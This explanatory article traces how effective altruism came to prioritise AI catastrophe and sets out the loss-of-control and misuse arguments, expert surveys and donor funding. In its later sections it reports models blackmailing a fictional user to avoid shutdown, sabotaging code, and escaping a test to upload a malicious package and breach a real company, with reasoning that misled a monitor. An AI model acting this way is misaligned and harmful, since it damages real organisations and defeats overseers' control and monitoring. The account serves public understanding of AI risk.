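# Effective Altruism and the Fight over AI Doomsday Arguments in Washington

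## What is effective altruism, and why did it turn to AI?

In mid-September 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The post went on to promise that the United States would stay "AI DOMINANT" (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

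Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. Its early followers were best known for buying malaria nets. Roughly speaking, the movement ended up in a Pentagon post about artificial intelligence (AI) because its members developed a method for ranking causes, and when some of them included the far future, AI ranked near the top. A separate community had already been warning about AI for years, and a very large donor took up its argument.

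### A pledge and a method

Effective altruism's moral starting point is an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972, before the movement existed. He argued that anyone who would ruin a pair of shoes to pull a drowning child out of a pond has the same reason to pay for cheap, life-saving help abroad. Jamil (2026) posted Singer's retelling in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. In it, Singer credits the thought experiment with helping to inspire the Oxford students who founded the movement.

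Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, Oxford, acted on the argument in 2009 by deciding to give away a large part of his income. That November he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and a fellow Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill. Members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they think most cost-effective. According to Giving What We Can's *Our history*, 64 people joined within a year, and membership now stands at 10,797. A sister project, 80,000 Hours, began giving career advice in 2011. The two groups wanted a shared legal parent, and that December seventeen people voted to name it the "Centre for Effective Altruism". Until then the usual term for such people had been "super-hardcore do-gooder", used jokingly for lack of a better one.

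In the United States, two former hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities do the most good per dollar. They reached similar conclusions without relying on philosophical arguments.

*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes EA as two projects: working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and acting on the answer. The definition doesn't require anyone to give a particular amount or support a particular cause. Two of its features later mattered a great deal for AI. Everyone's wellbeing counts equally, at least as a working assumption, and "evidence" includes more than randomized trials. MacAskill gives the example that no trial can measure the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries.

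Effective altruists choose between causes by asking about scale, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines each quantitatively. Scale is how much good would come from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar would increase those resources, which is larger when little is already being spent. Multiplying the three cancels the intermediate units and gives the good done per extra dollar.

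Cancer causes about three times as much of the world's ill-health as malaria (8% versus 2.7%), according to figures that 80,000 Hours collected in the late 2010s. But malaria receives far less money. Global spending to fight it was $3.9 billion in 2024, according to Lennon's *Malaria* (2025), while the US National Cancer Institute alone had a budget of about $7 billion. Bed nets are also effective against malaria. *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell in August 2026, describes a $276 million grant for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and estimates that they will avert roughly 67,000 deaths, which comes to about $4,100 per death averted.

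### Adding the future

The results of this method depend heavily on whose wellbeing is counted. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future, including people not yet born, is a leading moral priority. Longtermists apply impartiality across time as well as distance. If a child in Congo counts as much as a child next door, they argue, so does a child born in 2300, and there could be an enormous number of future people. Suppose that a trillion people might yet live (an invented figure, and a modest one by longtermist standards). Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives in expectation. Saving that many lives with bed nets, at $4,100 a life, would cost about $4 billion.

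80,000 Hours takes the longtermist view and scores the scale of problems from 0 to 16, with every two points standing for a factor of ten. A problem scores 14 if solving it would cut extinction risk by 1%, the same score as ending extreme poverty. The organization calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain and very sensitive to value judgments. That seems right, but it is a large concession, because the scores depend mostly on those rates.

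The weak point in the calculation is the one-in-a-million figure. Trials can measure what bed nets do, but no trial has shown that a particular grant changed the odds of extinction at all, let alone lowered them.

Effective altruists disagree about whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. When *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) asked members, the average answer was neutral, but only because respondents fell into two camps. People who aren't longtermists can also worry about AI if they think it could kill people who are alive today. Within EA, though, the two views often go together. Respondents who rated AI highly wanted to give longtermist causes almost twice the share of resources that others did.

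### The rationalists

Worry about AI is older than effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, nine years before Giving What We Can started in Oxford. He first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI but soon switched to trying to keep it from going wrong. From 2006 he wrote hundreds of blog posts on probability, cognitive bias and how to change one's mind, partly because he thought people reasoned too badly to follow the argument about AI. In 2009 these posts became the core of LessWrong, a discussion site whose regulars call themselves rationalists. They share an interest in reasoning more accurately, but not necessarily in charity.

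The two communities shared habits such as calculating expected value and a willingness to accept odd conclusions, and their members often lived together in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to MacAskill, when the Centre for Effective Altruism sought endorsements for its definition of EA, one of the leaders who signed was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

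### How AI moved up the list

Karnofsky's change of mind is probably the most consequential step, and he documented it well. In 2012 he posted a long critique on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. Two years later Nick Bostrom, who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*, an academic book on the danger from advanced AI. Funding then followed. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, noted in a 2015 overview that Elon Musk had given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks. GiveWell's staff also looked at the subject, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* warns that they had not examined the subject before and had not vetted the page to their usual standard.

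By May 2016 Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy, and he announced that AI would be a major priority there. His concern was "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. To justify the priority, he applied the three-part test in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rating the cause extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and "reasonable" on tractability. He called AI a bigger bet than any other focus area that year, though not necessarily in dollars.

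That September, Karnofsky (2016) published a further essay, *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, on how he had changed his mind. He says that Open Philanthropy deliberately gives major weight to individual leaders' judgment when it chooses causes. So the turn to AI required only a few people with a large budget behind them, not a majority of effective altruists.

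80,000 Hours reached a similar conclusion the same year. On its baseline assumptions, it rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, a gap of more than six points on its scale, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Readers who doubted the assumptions could take a quiz and change them.

Many ordinary members made the same shift, but more slowly. In its 2019 survey of the movement, Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in EA, found that 42% of respondents had switched their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved to the long-term future or catastrophic risk. Global poverty was still the largest single cause that year, followed by climate change and AI, according to *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*.

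AI had caught up by 2024. Pedersen and Moss found that 35% of roughly 1,850 survey respondents called AI risk a top priority, while 30% named global health and poverty and 21% named animal welfare. Respondents could name more than one. According to Ballan's summary, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, respondents asked to divide the movement's resources gave an average of 35% to longtermist causes, 37% to helping people in the near term and 24% to animals.

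Members who described themselves as highly engaged gave near-term human causes 30% of the total, while the less engaged gave them 46%. This difference probably explains some contradictory findings. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that active effective altruists find AI less promising than global health or animal welfare. A reply from people with larger samples called that overstated because the most engaged members lean the other way. All of these surveys rely on volunteers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, "AI movement" is the wrong description of EA's membership as a whole and closer to right for its core, which is likely the part that people in Washington meet. Funding for global health work such as malaria nets also continues. GiveWell expects to make close to $1 billion in grants in 2026, up from just over $400 million the year before.

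### Four groups that people confuse

Effective altruists try to do good, while rationalists try to think well. An effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and never thinks about AI is typical. Many people belong to both communities, though many rationalists find EA preachy or irrelevant.

AI safety researchers work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. EA money and career advice helped the field grow, and many of its researchers came through EA or LessWrong. Others, including the eminent computer scientists Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, came to the problem from within their own discipline. The labels are hard to apply even at a single company. Scribner notes that *Time* found deep EA ties among the early staff and funders of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, yet neither of the siblings who lead it, Dario and Daniela Amodei,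 has identified as an effective altruist.

Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. That would be well over a hundred million adults, while Giving What We Can has fewer than 11,000 members worldwide. EA may have helped spread the idea, but hardly any of these people can be effective altruists.

The catastrophic-risk camp consists of people who want AI policy to prioritize the dangers of mass death or loss of human control. It includes some, but not all, members of each of the four groups.

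### Washington before ChatGPT

For some years, the effective altruists who worked on AI paid more attention to the technical problem than to governments. Dewey opened his talk to the movement, *Potential risks from advanced AI*, with "strategic risks" because he thought EA had neglected them. By this he meant the ways powerful actors might react to the prospect of very capable AI.

Washington was already debating AI by then, but bias got more attention than superintelligence. In an October 2016 report, the Obama White House considered superintelligent AI and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Police were using face recognition,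 and the American Civil Liberties Union pressed Congress to restrict it. In 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required companies to check their automated systems for bias, but it never got a floor vote.

Congress also failed to pass a national privacy law. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, over the harvesting of Facebook users' data, led to years of drafting. In July 2022 a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never took it up.

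When the House antitrust subcommittee talked about competition, it was concerned with the market power of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, while defense officials meant competition with China. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and in 2021 the commission warned that the country was not prepared to compete in the AI era. Google engineers had meanwhile protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage.

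So the people working on AI policy in Washington were civil-rights lawyers, privacy advocates, academics who studied discrimination, antitrust staffers, company lobbyists and defense planners. Many of them belonged to what became the present-harms camp, which wants AI policy to prioritize harms already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and labor abuse. A few people from the catastrophic-risk camp had arrived by 2019, some with funding from Open Philanthropy, but they did not set the agenda. In October 2022 the Biden White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which listed five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated systems. The list did not include human loss of control over AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the Blueprint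 came out.

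## What is the argument that AI could destroy humanity?

People in the catastrophic-risk camp make two arguments, and someone can accept either one and reject the other. The first is that humans could lose control of AI systems that have goals nobody intended. The second is that humans could use AI to kill on an enormous scale, most plausibly by engineering a disease.

### Losing control

The loss-of-control argument runs roughly like this:

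1. Developers may build AI systems that exceed human ability at work that brings power, such as science, business, hacking and persuasion.
2. The goals of those systems may differ from what their developers intended.
3. Many different goals give a capable system reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown, because both make success more likely.
4. Humans may fail to stop such systems, and so lose control for good.

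Probably the most careful version comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. He split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

- 65% that developers will be able to build the relevant systems
- 80% that they will have strong incentives to do so
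- 40% that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive
- 65% that some of the unsafe systems will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage
- 40% that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power
- 95% that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects

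Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5%. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Changing both of the 40% figures to 60% would be enough to do that, since it brings the product to about 12%. He called the number "highly-unstable" and said he mainly wanted to lay out the argument so that people could disagree with it productively.

The claim about ability sounded speculative in 2021 and is now the easiest to defend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. If AI speeds up AI research, people will have less time to notice problems and fix them. Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic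 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown.

The claim about goals is based on how developers train large language models. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, rather than writing a goal into it, and more than one set of goals can produce the same scores. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that loses points for lying. It may learn not to lie, or it may learn "don't tell lies that would get detected", and the developer can't easily tell which.

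The claim that an AI would seek resources and resist shutdown, which outsiders often find the strangest part of the argument, doesn't require machines to crave power. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that most goals "could make use of resources currently being used by humans". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this alongside a similar remark by Nick Bostrom.

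Experiments offer some support for this. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic got models from several companies to blackmail a fictional user to avoid shutdown. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), added cases of newer models sabotaging code and assisting with fraud. The researchers designed these scenarios to draw out bad behavior, so the results are evidence of what models will sometimes do, but much weaker evidence of how often they do it in ordinary work.

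The step from seeking power to keeping it looks like the weakest part of the argument, and Carlsmith didn't think it was certain. An AI that is better than humans could still be far from all-powerful. A system trying to take over would need money, computers and probably factories and laboratories, and would face defenders with their own AI. People also react to scares. Several rich countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and nobody has built an industry in human cloning.

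Carlsmith points out, however, that more capable systems will be better at predicting which behavior humans would catch, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. Companies may also patch the behavior they can see without fixing its cause, or carry on because their competitors do. He compares this to climate change, which is still a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The argument also doesn't require a single AI to rule the world. Chimpanzees have very little say in their own future, even though no single human rules them.

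People worried about catastrophic risk often make that comparison, but it has an obvious flaw, which Carlsmith also points out. Chimpanzees had no part in designing humans, whereas humans can shape the AI systems they build.

In 2023, the evidence for this argument was thin. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examined each of Carlsmith's premises separately. There was good evidence of AI systems exploiting badly specified objectives, but no public example of one seeking power in the way the argument requires.

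### Misuse

The misuse argument is that AI could help a person who wants to cause mass death but doesn't know how, even if the AI has no bad goals of its own. Most of the discussion is about pathogens, because a disease that spreads from person to person can kill far more people than its maker could reach directly. If AI gives many more people the necessary skill, one of them may eventually use it. A company can make the models it hosts refuse dangerous requests, but it can't enforce those refusals on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

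This is more an argument about mass death than extinction, since a disease that kills everyone would be much harder to make than one that kills millions. But millions of deaths would be reason enough for a government to act.

The dispute is over how much a model adds to what textbooks, journals and search engines already offer. Researchers call the difference "uplift", and early trials found little of it. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, a think tank, compared teams that used a chatbot to plan a mock biological attack with teams that didn't. All had internet access, and RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. OpenAI tested 100 people that month and found a slight improvement that also wasn't statistically significant.

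Those were tests on paper. Skeptics argue that the hard part is the lab work of growing and handling a virus, which takes practice and equipment. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site put 153 novices in a real laboratory and gave them harmless tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet.

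There is decent evidence that the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 didn't turn amateurs into bioweapon makers. That evidence is less informative about the much stronger models of late 2026, or about people with laboratory training. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons (reprinted by the blogger Mowshowitz, 2026, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The blocked attempts suggest that some people are trying, but they don't prove that the models' help would have worked, and Amodei was defending his company's record at the time.

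### A small probability times a large number

Neither argument has to be likely to succeed for it to dominate a list of priorities. Suppose a government has $1 billion and two proposals. A road-safety program would save 100 lives, almost for certain. That is $10 million per life, in the region of what US regulators consider worth paying. An AI safety program would almost certainly make no difference. But suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone this century, and the program would remove one-thousandth of that risk. The expected number of American lives saved is:

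0.01 × 0.001 × 340,000,000 = 3,400

The AI program saves 34 times as many expected lives as the alternative, even though it has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Counting everyone alive, not only Americans, raises its expected lives saved to about 80,000. Counting a trillion future people, as a longtermist might, raises the number to 10 million.

Every number about AI in that example is invented, and critics object that invented probabilities can justify anything. Philosophers call the extreme case "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little you believe him, he can always name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. A program could also backfire, for example by speeding up a race between companies. If it is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same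 amount, its expected benefit is zero.

Defenders reply that governments can't avoid this kind of guess. Nobody has measured the probability of nuclear war either, and a government that ignores the risk is still betting that it's low. Carlsmith similarly argues that people's actions express bets about the future even when they refuse to state odds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concedes that nobody has an objective probability of an AI catastrophe, but treats experts' subjective estimates as useful for setting policy. Defenders add that those estimates are far higher than the mugger's one in a trillion.

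Estimates of the risk, however, differ enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio's is 20%. With Bengio's estimate, the AI program in the example saves 68,000 American lives in expectation. With LeCun's, it saves fewer than 34, and the road-safety program saves more. Sources can also disagree about one person's estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50%.

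The defenders seem right that officials should take a catastrophe seriously if well-informed people give it a probability of several percent. Their case for the remedy is less convincing, because the ranking depends as much on the one-thousandth figure as on the probability of catastrophe, and that figure is as untested as the one-in-a-million cut in the earlier comparison with bed nets.

### What policymakers were shown

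People in Washington mostly encountered the argument through open letters, a magazine article, a story and a book, rather than as a list of premises.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter raised the risks of propaganda and job losses as well as the loss of control of civilization. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, Bengio and Russell, but the leading laboratories did not pause.

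Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter because he thought its demands were too weak. A week later he wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely and worldwide. He wanted them to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop such training. He was calling for states to enforce an international agreement, not for private violence, but people remembered the airstrikes. When a reporter asked about his warning at the next day's White House briefing, people in the room laughed.

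Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a much shorter text, and hardly anyone laughed at it. It was a single sentence calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It contained no argument and no policy, which probably helped it attract signatures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, cites the statement as part of a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. That description is too strong, because although hundreds of prominent people signed, LeCun, for one, did not agree.

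*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the argument as a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and deceives its developers. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons, while in the other the United States slows down in time and a small committee ends up with enormous power. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. In August 2026, Mowshowitz judged in *AI #181* that the scenario's predictions for 2026 had "mostly happened". That counts in favor of the group's ability to forecast AI progress, but the scenario doesn't have AI wiping out humanity until after 2026.

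Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like current methods. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six uncertain steps, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think most of the steps are close to certain. Much of the disagreement is about whether people could learn from failures with AI, as engineers usually do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive the first serious failure. Carlsmith thinks a series of smaller failures could plausibly come first, and that people could correct some of them.

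Officials also had a more cautious source in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs (Bengio, 2026). A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations gives technical feedback on the report, which does not endorse any particular policy.

### Surveys of experts

The newest large survey, the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Forecasters estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events over short periods. These figures are not estimates of extinction risk, since an event as deadly as a single plane crash could meet the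 threshold.

The extinction estimate that policymakers hear most often comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that invited about 20,000 AI researchers and got 2,778 responses, roughly 14%. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as extinction.

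The answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put nearly the same question to attendees of a Harvard event on the subject, and their mean answer before it began was 50.5%.

The wording of survey questions may matter as much. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took the existential-risk view for granted. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection and the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. When researchers at University College London asked AI researchers an open-ended question about their worries about AI, only 3% mentioned existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*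 (2026). The two results are compatible, since a researcher can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still mention misinformation first.

An earlier project, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, tested whether debate would bring people closer to agreement. From June to October 2022, specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% for AI specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters, and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap.

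The question predates today's models. Müller and Bostrom (2016) found in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome from superhuman AI at about one in three.

The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers outside effective altruism take the danger seriously. But their answers are a poor guide to how large the danger is, because nobody can check such long-range forecasts yet, and people who are skilled at building AI aren't necessarily skilled at predicting its effects over decades.

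### The incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and then breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats wrote to the two companies in August. Anthropic had by then searched its own records, and its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organizations. The company later found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January.

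In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. It was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service, opened an account on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

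The model kept writing that the episode was a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of it with stronger hints that it was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence with bias. The company also admitted that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

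In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access, so a configuration mistake can't explain every incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

Some observers were unimpressed. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, describes the OpenAI breach as mainly a failure of containment and draws the same lessons from the Anthropic cases. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who parodied the disclosure as a boast that Anthropic was "much better than OpenAI" because it had three incidents.

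The incidents do support parts of the loss-of-control argument. Models sometimes left tests that their developers wanted them to stay inside. Mythos 5 sought money, accounts and credentials because they were useful for its task, a very small-scale example of the resource-seeking described in the argument. Its reasoning that the environment was simulated also misled one of the monitors that Anthropic later tried on the transcript.

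These incidents fall far short of showing that AI could cause extinction. People had told the models to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence, and nobody had to fight a model for control. One model stopped its attack once it realized the target was real, though it usually continued in reruns.

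Carlsmith expected that failures like these might come first and that people might contain them. It is less clear whether people are also correcting the cause. In a replication of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The lower rate is an improvement, but the newer models took those actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is unsure how well the result applies to the real world.

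Anthropic has become slightly less reassuring about its own models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company listed ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

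In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. The reviewers were less persuaded by Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

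If AI's limited ability is the main reason not to worry, that reassurance may not last long. In November METR had much fuller access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

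## Who paid for the new AI policy groups in Washington?

Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist, have been the largest source of money for Washington's AI-risk groups. Most of the rest came from fortunes made in Skype and cryptocurrency. In late 2022, one of the cryptocurrency fortunes was found to consist largely of money that belonged to other people.

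### From a Facebook fortune to a policy paper

The couple's money usually passes through several organizations before it reaches anyone who writes a policy paper. Moskovitz and Tuna put it into their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, investigates possible grants and recommends them to Good Ventures, which for years accepted nearly all of its recommendations. Grantees sometimes then fund other groups. Matsakis (2023) traced one such chain in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $2.7 million for work on AI governance to Rethink Priorities, the research group that surveys EA's members, and Rethink Priorities funded a new think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Four organizations stood between Moskovitz and a Senate aide reading an IAPS paper in the fall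 of 2023. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants in a database, but the aide would have had to look them up.

By October 2023 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Matsakis. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and a forecast of more than $1 billion for 2026, including $352 million in August alone, which is more than the 2023 figure. Adding these to the 2023 figure gives about $850 million by the end of 2025 and a projected $1.85 billion by the end of 2026. These sums are rough because they leave out the last months of 2023 and the categories may not match.

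Coefficient gives two reasons for the rush. It thinks AI capable of transforming the world may arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors, and wants organizations to be big enough to use the donors' money well.

Very little of the largest grants goes to Washington policy work. Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Redwood Research, a technical lab, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years. The announcement has no separate figure for policy, so the $1 billion is a poor measure of what Coefficient spends on influencing the government. Coefficient intends to do more policy work in Washington, and recently hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress,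 a think tank there, to lead it.

Moskovitz and Tuna also fund causes other than AI. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts Coefficient's giving since 2011 at $7 billion, most of it from the couple, with another $2 billion expected in 2026. A large share goes to global health. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the programs GiveWell recommends would receive $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028, including $2 billion to expand its malaria work.

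### Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is a smaller donor with blunter aims. He funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025, most of them meant to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. His published priorities include certification of data centers, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He has also invested in one of the companies he wants governments to restrain, leading a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

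Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause. FLI was a fairly small nonprofit until 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, gave it a vast quantity of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. FLI valued the gift at about $665 million in its tax filing, although selling so many coins pushes down their price. Even so, FLI no longer needed Moskovitz or anyone else to approve of its campaigns, which may help explain why it has been more willing than most of Open Philanthropy's grantees to confront AI companies.

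In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that donors like these had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) traces his claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She says Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried together put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI.

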